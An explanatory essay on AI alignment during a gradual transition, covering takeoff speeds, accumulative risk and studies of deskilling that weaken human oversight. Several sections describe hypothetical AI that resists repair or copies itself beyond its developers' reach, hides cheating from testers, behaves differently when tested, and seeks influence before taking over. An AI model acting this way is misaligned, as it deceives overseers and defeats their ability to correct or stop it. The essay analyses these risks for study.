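# AI alignment when humans and AI integrate gradually

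## What a gradual transition means for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on the wishes of the people they should serve. Much of the writing on it describes a separate machine that becomes dangerous at a recognisable moment. In a gradual transition to advanced AI, capability, use and authority instead grow in many steps, none of them decisive.

Three invented examples show what a gradual transition might look like. A doctor lets a program write up her consultation notes. The next year she asks it for a second opinion on difficult scans, the year after that she reads its opinion first, and eventually she looks at a scan herself only when the program marks it as uncertain. An insurance office uses software to sort incoming claims, then to draft decisions, and then to settle small claims without a clerk, and it raises the limit for small claims every year. A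 health ministry uses a model to forecast hospital demand. Its officials start to set budgets from the forecasts, and after some years the staff who could forecast demand without the model have retired. Each step saved money or caught errors, and somebody competent approved it. Nobody involved could name the year when machines took over, and it isn't obvious that "took over" is the right description.

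### Alignment, principal and agency

Alignment is the degree to which an AI or an institution acts on the wishes of the people it should serve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the word to both because it argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. For example, an insurer's software may follow the insurer's instructions perfectly while the insurer treats its policyholders worse every year, in which case the AI is aligned but the institution isn't. The paper leaves aside whether an aligned system is also ethical or just.

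An AI's principal is the person or group whose wishes it should follow. The claims software's principal is the insurer, and the claimant has no say. The principal of the doctor's program is harder to identify, since the doctor, the hospital, the patient and the company that sells the program all have some claim to that role.

Agency is a person's ability to form their own judgments and goals and to affect the world through their choices. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control similarly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If the ministry's model fails after the forecasters have retired, the officials can no longer plan, but no machine has gained the power they lost. Control also comes in degrees and at different levels. The doctor might lose control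 over how scans are read but still control which treatment to choose.

An AI system can therefore be aligned with people while they lose agency. A program that always gives the doctor the diagnosis she would have wanted scores well on alignment, even if she can no longer reach a diagnosis without it.

### Four things that "gradual" can mean

The word covers at least four processes, and evidence about one often settles nothing about the others.

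AI capability can grow smoothly, with each new system only somewhat better than the last, even if all of that growth happens inside a laboratory. If a company improved a model a little every week for two years without releasing anything, its engineers would see steady progress, but everyone else would see a sudden jump on the day of release.

AI can spread slowly through society even if its capabilities improve suddenly. A single breakthrough might produce a far better diagnostic program in one month, and hospitals might still take fifteen years to adopt it, because they have to buy equipment, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation, calls the speeds of these two processes "capabilities takeoff speed" and "impact takeoff speed". It also shows how they reinforce each other. Better AI automates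 more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up hardware research, and these lead to better AI.

An AI system can gain authority gradually even if the technology doesn't change. For example, a benefits office might buy a scoring program and never update it. At first, caseworkers see the score beside the file. Later they need a supervisor's signature to depart from it, and eventually the decision letter goes out unless somebody objects. The program is no more capable than before and no other office has bought it, yet it now decides cases. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) repeats a distinction from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, between active loss of control, in which an AI system's behaviour undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.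 The benefits office's loss of control is passive, and a more aligned program would not have prevented it.

The boundary between person and machine can also blur, even for a single user. A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading brain activity, stimulating it, or both. When a paralysed man uses one to reach for a cup, the software may complete the movement based on its prediction of what he intends. There is then no clear answer to who performed the last part of the movement, even though the software does not change, hardly anyone else has the device, and he has given up no authority over anybody. Someone who drafts every letter with an AI assistant might find it similarly hard to say who formed an opinion in one of them.

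These differences affect who has time to react. If capabilities grow smoothly, developers have a chance to find faults in weaker systems, and if AI spreads slowly, regulators have a chance to watch the early adopters. When authority is transferred piecemeal, people have little chance to react unless someone tracks what has been handed over.

### The takeover story and its three assumptions

*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay that looks back on the older debate, summarizes the classic scenario and associates it especially with the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this scenario, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning far beyond people in every important respect, within days, weeks or perhaps months. It does so through recursive self-improvement, in which the AI redesigns itself and each improved version is better at redesigning. Without a future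 technical breakthrough, the resulting AI does not care whether humans live or die.

*The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, sets out the reasoning behind such scenarios. It argues that solving hard problems over long periods is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. The chess program Stockfish pursues a win whatever the opponent does. A much more general system that pursued a wrong goal with the same persistence would treat people, and any attempt to change its goal or switch it off, as obstacles.

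The AI in this story is an agent with its own goal, separate from people. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, object that debates about control assume this separation even though AI increasingly operates inside people's attention, reasoning and choices. They suggest that users absorb AI-generated preferences and habits of reasoning into their picture of themselves, and they conclude that alignment has to be a property of the person and the AI together. That conclusion goes further than the observation supports. Theirs is a position paper, built mostly on theories of mind, and an assistant can shape every judgment a doctor makes and still run on a company's servers under objectives the company chose. Integration does make behaviour harder to attribute. When a doctor and a program produce a diagnosis together, an observer cannot tell from the result whose aims it served.

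A second, usually tacit, assumption is that the principal's values stay fixed. MIRI divides the technical problem into outer alignment, which is picking the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting that goal into the system. It considers outer alignment hard because human values are too complex to write down. Change is a separate difficulty from complexity, since with enough effort a developer might learn a complicated but fixed target. Chin and colleagues insist that anyone in control keeps setting and resetting goals, and the AI may influence how those goals are reset. If five years with the program have shaped the doctor's idea of a good consultation, her satisfaction with the program is partly a measure of its influence on her.

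The story also depends on there being a moment after which correction is no longer possible. MIRI expects developers to face many problems on "the first critical try", with little time to iterate, since a powerful system with the wrong goal would resist repair. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a similar view in the founding literature, that a capable system either remains under human control or does not. It contrasts this with a later view that loss of control accumulates through drift and dependency. The ministry has no critical try, because its officials could go back to making their own forecasts in any year, but this would get harder each year as fewer people remember how.

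### From hours to doubling times

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped establish the idea of a very short takeoff. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a brief essay that predates his book of the same name, describes a machine that improves itself in ever faster cycles and reaches radical superintelligence within "weeks, hours". He offered this as one type of scenario, and the essay also allows for a transition that is "more gradual and multi-polar", with no single dominant system.

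Bostrom's 2014 book classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives his categories: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. It also quotes a definition based on economic growth instead of duration, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Under this definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

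A "slow" takeoff could still be fast. In Christiano's sense, it includes a period in which output doubles in four years, which requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. That is some six times faster than 3 per cent growth, at which output takes about 23 years to double. If such a takeoff ran its course in a few years, it would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme. People who say they expect a slow takeoff may therefore mean a century of adjustment or one very turbulent decade.

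AI Impacts also searched the historical record for growth faster than "slow", meaning that world output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in as few as 4,000 years before, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though the records are sparse. Every later acceleration, including the industrial revolution, followed a slower doubling. This favours Christiano's expectation, but the older exception appears to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, which weakens the case if AI will change as much as farming did.

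The definitions reflect a disagreement about whether weaker AI systems will have transformed the world before superintelligence arrives. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Yudkowsky's reply that progress can look continuous in hindsight, once somebody knows which measure to plot, even if it didn't look that way beforehand. The essay adds that people who expect a slower takeoff have less reason to concentrate on getting every technical detail right in advance and more reason to build the capacity to steer governments and companies.

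Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, and Christiano by how quickly economic output doubles. Neither measures who holds authority. A government ministry could lose its ability to plan while the economy grew at 3 per cent a year, and a takeoff defined by output would not have begun.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) moved the question from how fast AI progresses to how a catastrophe comes about. In it, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligent AI. Kasirzadeh finds this hypothesis in the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that an existential catastrophe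 must be "the decisive moment of human history". Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

In one hypothesis, the trouble starts with a single superintelligence, spreads everywhere at once and keeps accelerating. In the accumulative hypothesis, it starts with many AI systems that have local effects, spreads along particular connections between sectors and compounds slowly. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have worn down trust and stability when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and unrest spreads. Governments are too busy with crises and broken infrastructure at home to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

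Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that shocks are irreversible.

Accumulative risk is also narrower than the gradual transition in the opening case, because it still ends in a crash with a trigger that historians could date. The doctor, the insurer and the ministry might carry on for decades without a crash. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that doesn't require one and could even coincide with rising prosperity.

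Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts are too smooth because they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow things down. In his view, people who see a threat to their work or standing organise, resist and change the course of the technology, so the path may branch, reverse or jump. The criticism is mostly fair but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's schematic curve of rising risk allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion. Neither work settles the empirical question of whether that pressure would usually overcome organised opposition.

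Suppose AI arrives gradually, as part of how people think, act and govern, with no single release that decides the outcome. Which parts of the alignment problem shrink because people can correct mistakes as they appear, which grow because the people correcting them are changing too, and which stay the same?

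## Alignment problems that become easier

In the sudden-takeover scenario, alignment is hard partly because there is so little time. Developers have to get a powerful system right on the first try, with no experience of anything similar. One system can get so far ahead that nothing can keep it in check, and governments, courts and employers have no time to adapt. A gradual transition eases each of these problems, but only under conditions that may not hold.

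### More than one try

Engineers normally make things reliable by building them, watching them fail and repairing them. MIRI's argument about the first critical try is that this works for an AI system too weak to prevent the repair, but a more capable one might copy itself to computers outside its developer's reach. Tests on weaker systems can't settle how a more capable one would behave, because the weaker systems had no real opportunity to resist. The first system with that opportunity is therefore the first real test, and if it fails, there is no chance to repair it and try again.

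If capability grows in small steps, the last harmless system is nearly as capable as the first dangerous one. Developers who jumped from a program that writes short scripts to one that can run a company would have to guess whether their safety methods still worked. If they built fifty intermediate systems, they could test the methods on each and drop any that stopped working. They still couldn't test their methods in advance on the first system able to resist repair, but that system would differ less from the ones they had already tested.

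Authority can grow in steps too. An insurer might let software settle claims of up to £200, check a sample of the decisions, and raise the limit to £300 only if the sample looks good. No single increase is critical. But this works only if the insurer can tell good decisions from bad ones.

Paul Christiano described how that could stop being true in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it works better for goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them work out what is true. In his scenario, people notice the difference for a while and improve their measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning, and they leave improving the measures to the same trial and error. The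 insurer, for instance, might see complaints fall because the software settles claims fairly, or because it words refusals in a way that discourages appeals. If the insurer can't tell which from its records, more trial and error will not help.

### A lead that rivals can close

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever holds it could dominate the world. In scenarios where AI progresses suddenly, one system gains this lead before any other comes close. If progress is gradual and the methods spread, competitors have systems of similar strength at every stage and can defend themselves.

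The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that knowledge of how to build AI models won't stay secret, because hundreds of thousands of specialists have it and most of them work in private companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most tasks.) They estimate that Chinese developers are at most six to twelve months behind American ones, and they think a country gains more from using AI well than from building it first. The leading American companies are also close to each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, a weekly review of AI news, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities and three points behind on another.

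The advantage a lead gives depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubled every two years, a developer six months ahead would have a system about 19 per cent more capable than its rival's. If it doubled every month, the same lead would make the system 64 times as capable. These figures are only illustrative, because capability has no agreed unit, but they show why a short lag is reassuring only while progress is fairly slow.

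Competition between AI systems with similar capabilities can stop one system from dominating the others, but it does much less to stop AI systems in general from gaining power over people, especially if several companies have trained their models by similar methods and the models fail in similar ways.

### Learning from weaker systems

If AI arrives gradually, developers can test weaker systems first. Everyone may also get warning shots, meaning failures serious enough to attract attention but small enough to survive.

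Experience has already revealed problems that forecasts missed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions, and the mental harm that can follow when a chatbot keeps agreeing with its user, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had thought imminent had not materialised. Developers could hardly have prepared for these unexpected problems by reasoning alone, but they could work on them once they were visible.

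But people can learn only from failures they hear about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and warns that similar incidents could go unreported under European law. Its other examples of the risk are a May incident at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

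Christiano pointed out in 2019 that if companies promptly fix every small failure, the public may never see a medium-sized one. Expensive precautions may then be delayed while people wait for a clear warning that doesn't come. Companies can't sensibly leave faults in place to educate the public, so the remedy would have to be better reporting of small failures, though people may still not act on what they learn.

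### Time to adapt, and AI as "normal" technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest optimistic account of a gradual transition. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change whole economies. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations slowly reorganise around them, and each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

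In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan illustrated the slowest stage with the electrification of factories. Factory owners first tried replacing the big steam engine with an electric generator without changing anything else, which didn't work. The benefits came after about 40 years, when owners had learned to carry power wherever they needed it and reorganised buildings, training and hiring around the assembly line.

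On this account, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and the long process of bringing it from the laboratory into daily use gives them many chances to intervene. Self-improving AI would not remove these chances, because many limits on an AI system are external to it. If a system designed a promising drug in an afternoon, the drug would still need clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

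Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability (what a system can do) from power (what its surroundings allow it to do). A model that could run a company has no power over one until somebody puts it in charge. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point beyond which people cannot stay in control. They think businesses have good commercial reasons to supervise their AI, and that regulators can add to those reasons. They say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In the keynote, Narayanan added that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be dystopian, however well aligned the systems were, so the safety measure that matters is to refuse them that role.

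In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but human and organisational change to set the pace, so impressive new models don't by themselves refute their argument. They have some evidence that such models are not yet dependable workers. According to the keynote, the accuracy of leading AI agents rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here covers whether an agent succeeds consistently, copes with small changes, recognises its own errors and fails in ways that people can undo. In a separate trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

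The AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both slow adoption and easy control in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and the researcher Ajeya Cotra debated a more specific disagreement in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Narayanan said that AI would often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can progress. Cotra asked what would follow if models could instead carry over skills from fields where data is easy to collect. If they can, a new model could already be competent when an insurance office starts using it, and one of the main reasons for expecting adoption to take decades would no longer hold.

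Slow adoption also doesn't slow attackers, who can cause harm without reorganising a company first, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). They don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, but concede that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work this takes. Whatever makes a hospital slow to adopt AI may also make it slow to defend itself against AI.

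Time therefore helps only if people use it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the condition as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that matter, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop AI systems. The gap between them widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control, even if both grow slowly. There is no agreed measure of either. A widening gap is not necessarily dangerous if the safeguards started with plenty of margin.

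Narayanan and Kapoor say that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their case is strongest for hospitals, law firms and insurers, and weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it.

### Smooth growth, abrupt behaviour

Suppose a system ends up with a wrong goal. It could achieve a fifth of that goal by cooperating with its developers, all of it by a successful takeover, and none of it by a failed one. A takeover attempt is then the better option only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If each new version raised that chance by two percentage points, testers would see good behaviour at 5, 11 and 19 per cent, then defiance at 21. The behaviour would change completely between two consecutive versions, even though capability had grown smoothly.

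Deception can also make a worsening trend look like an improvement. Suppose successive models all cheat on 10 per cent of their tasks but get better at hiding it. If testers catch 90 per cent of the cheating by an early model, 50 per cent by a later one and 5 per cent by the latest, the recorded rate falls from 9 per cent to 5 per cent and then to 0.5 per cent. Models that hid nothing and cheated less each time could produce the same figures.

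These examples are invented, but they all involve a system that behaves differently when it is being tested, which developers already have to deal with. Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). When a weak model misunderstands an instruction, the tester sees it fail, but a strong model could understand the instruction, pass the test and do something else later. Years of correcting misunderstandings would prepare developers poorly for that.

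Christiano's 2019 essay suggests that because training changes a model a little at a time, the model might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too unsophisticated to gain anything by seeking influence. He countered that the model eventually becomes sophisticated enough. If it still understands the intended goal imperfectly at that point, training could improve its score equally well by making it seek influence slightly more or by making it understand the goal slightly better. He did not know how often this would happen but found it very plausible as the default. Gradual training therefore helps if a model understands the goal well enough before it becomes sophisticated enough to gain from seeking influence.

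### Integration before a seizure of power

The second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a gradual build-up that ends in sudden failure. Systems that seek influence first get it by making money for their owners, giving sensible policy advice and doing nothing alarming. People connect more and more of the economy and government to them. At some point society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, and from then on the systems have less to gain from behaving well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off the first failures, which cause others. Christiano also described a quieter version in which military leaders give an order, nobody carries it out, and their attempts to respond run into the same problem.

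Gradual integration complicates the distinction between capability and power. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people decide how much power an AI system gets, but in a gradual transition they may decide to give it a great deal, for good reasons and in small amounts. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, arranges loss-of-control scenarios by how much power people had handed over before any AI misbehaved. At one extreme, an AI that nobody was using escapes from a locked-down laboratory. Towards the other, AI systems already do most of a laboratory's security work, or run the army and the police, which makes sabotage or coercion easier. Gradual integration moves the world towards that second extreme, so an AI would need less additional capability to take over.

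Christiano's present view is more urgent than the one in the essay. He helped to invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that even a US president would be powerless to stop them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives Christiano's estimate for the coming year alone. Gibbs reports that he also said such a system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. That would be easier in a society that already relied on the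 system.

These are one expert's judgments, and a figure like 10 per cent can't be checked because there are no past AI takeovers to compare it with. They show that someone can expect gradual progress without being optimistic. Christiano wrote in 2019 that he would be scared even with several years to prepare. He also thought the same basic problems would arise in a faster takeoff, but inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

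### How gradual progress has been

Everyday use of AI has often grown slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide cites a survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. But use can grow quickly once a barrier is removed. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

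Capability has risen faster, though unevenly. The accuracy scores in Narayanan's keynote rose steeply while reliability lagged. Kapoor and colleagues say that AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones is growing.

An agent's score can rise steeply even when its underlying ability improves steadily. If a project takes fifty steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes about 0.5 per cent of projects (0.9⁵⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it completes about 60 per cent (0.99⁵⁰). The steep rise still matters to a freelancer competing with the agent, because clients pay for finished projects.

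AI progress may also be speeding up. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that events were accelerating and that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. Gibbs reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026) that Christiano, in his first Hinton Lecture, called the field's course over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". These are impressions rather than measurements, but if progress has sped up, estimates based on earlier years will overstate how long institutions have to adapt.

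The public also sees progress late. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in 2026 that publicly available AI was at most a few months behind the most capable systems. They used this estimate to argue against relying on access restrictions, but AI can improve a lot in a few months when progress is fast.

Hospitals, regulators and outside researchers gain experience with publicly released models, which may be weaker than the ones that pose the greatest risk. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research has still deployed it, but without most of the customers, licences and liability rules that slow adoption elsewhere.

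Progress up to late 2026 has been gradual in that many models came one after another and competitors stayed close. But capabilities have not grown slowly, and the people with the most advance notice work at the companies building the models. The table applies these findings to the problems in the sudden-takeover story.

| Problem | Effect of a gradual transition | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Having no experience with similar systems | Removed | Weaker systems come first, and people can study them |
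| Having to succeed on the first critical try | Reduced | The last step is shorter, provided people can recognise failures along the way |
| One system gaining a decisive advantage over its rivals | Reduced | Rivals stay close, provided progress is not so fast that a few months' lead is decisive |
| Having no time for institutions to adapt | Reduced | Most organisations adopt AI slowly, but attackers and AI companies need not |
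| Faults that appear only when a system can hide them or profit from them | Unchanged | Small steps in capability can still produce sudden changes in behaviour |
| AI systems together gaining power over people | Unchanged at best | Competition between AI systems does not protect people, and integration gives the systems access in advance |

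## Offloading thought and the ability to check AI

A gradual transition gives people many chances to correct an AI system, but they can only use those chances if they recognise its mistakes. A doctor whose program handles some scans alone would have to look at those scans herself to catch an error, and she would still have to be good at reading them, but she gets less practice every year.

### From saved effort to lost skill

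Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task demands, such as writing a shopping list, using a calculator or asking a chatbot to draft a letter. The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed the subject in 2016. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), the literature describes a trade-off in which people do better on the task at hand but remember or master less of what they offloaded. People also often misjudge their own abilities when they decide whether to use the aid.

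People can lose a skill without deciding to give it up. An aid saves effort, so its user practises less, and the skill weakens or never forms. Unaided work then feels harder, which makes the aid more attractive. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two reasons why this process might reinforce itself. Once AI has answered in seconds, people may come to feel that an ordinary amount of effort is too much. People who never work alone also don't find out what they can do without help, so they may give up sooner.

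Deskilling covers both losing an ability and never acquiring it. An experienced doctor who uses AI to read scans might become worse at reading them, while a trainee who has always had the AI might never become good at it. The trainee is less likely to notice because they have no earlier performance to compare with.

A lot of deskilling is harmless. For example, hardly anyone needs to extract square roots by hand. Losing a skill matters for alignment when people need that skill to judge what the AI has done.

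### What a checker needs to know

Human oversight depends on someone being able to tell good output from bad, whether people are rating a model's answers for training or an insurer is auditing its software's decisions. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, identify the skills this requires in programming. A supervisor has to read code to verify what it does, debug it to find out why it fails, and understand the underlying concepts to judge whether the design is sensible. Remembering exact syntax matters much less, so a programmer could forget some of it and still supervise well.

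*Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a formal model of AI use that separates a person's unaided ability from the stock of AI-assisted work they could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. That stock can grow even if ability doesn't fall. For example, a programmer who is as skilled as before but now approves ten times as much code may understand a much smaller share of it.

Better AI can partly make up for weaker checkers. Suppose the insurer's software gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and an auditor catches 80 per cent of the errors, so she misses 10. If her skill declines until she catches only 40 per cent, she misses 30. But if a new version of the software makes only 20 errors, she misses 12 at that lower rate, close to the original 10. This works for unintended mistakes but offers little reassurance about a system that has learned to hide its errors.

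Alignment researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found only 10 on threats to users' cognition and mental health, and none of those concerned deskilling. A keyword search will miss some relevant work, such as studies of over-reliance that use other terms, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

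### Trials that take the AI away

Researchers can find out whether AI help weakens people by giving it to a randomly chosen group, taking it away and then testing everyone. Random assignment matters because people who choose to rely on AI may differ from those who don't. Liu and colleagues ran three such trials with 1,222 paid online participants.

In the first experiment, 354 people were asked to solve 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57 per cent on average, against 74 per cent in the control group. The AI group also skipped 20 per cent of the problems, against 11 per cent in the control group, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

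This result has a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and participants with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the final problems, the two groups would have tied at about 55 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but the tie shows that the exclusions could account for the whole gap.

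Liu and colleagues pointed out the problem themselves and repeated the trial with 667 people. This time everyone began with three easy problems without help, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They lost similar shares of both groups, about 12 and 13 per cent. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions its members had already seen and disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77 per cent, but was still larger than chance would usually produce. The skip rates were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference chance could easily explain.

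The gap was wider in a trial of 201 people answering reading-comprehension questions, where one group solved 76 per cent and skipped 8 per cent, while the other solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent. Across the trials, the evidence is fairly consistent that people did worse, but mixed on whether they gave up more easily.

The losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers. In the repeat of the fractions trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used it that way, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the losses. The 37 participants who reported not using it at all solved 89 per cent, compared with the control group's 77 per cent, though neither group had used AI. The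 groups therefore probably differed in ways that three easy problems didn't measure, such as how much they liked fractions.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. The control group had just practised on problems that the other participants could hand to the AI. The trials therefore can't distinguish a loss of ability from a missed warm-up, and nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted until the next morning.

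*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes an experiment on real schoolwork. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and some without AI.

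KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a mathematics test taken without it. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI. Because the researchers decided who got which chatbot, this is much better evidence than the fractions trial that a chatbot's design matters. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so they had little reason to change how they used it.

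The programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin is the most directly relevant to oversight. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar code library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, code reading and concepts. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the average score was 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, and debugging suffered in particular. On average, the AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

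Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the 26 AI users into six patterns. People who had the assistant write code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent on the quiz. People who delegated everything averaged 39 per cent, and those who kept asking the AI to fix their errors averaged 24 per cent. With only about four people per pattern, and each person free to choose how to use the assistant, these figures do little more than justify a larger experiment.

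### Endoscopists and essay writers

The best-known evidence from working professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 such examinations, and that the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

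A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the comparison can't show what caused it, because the patients, the season or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Margondai and colleagues list further published objections: the patients did differ in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

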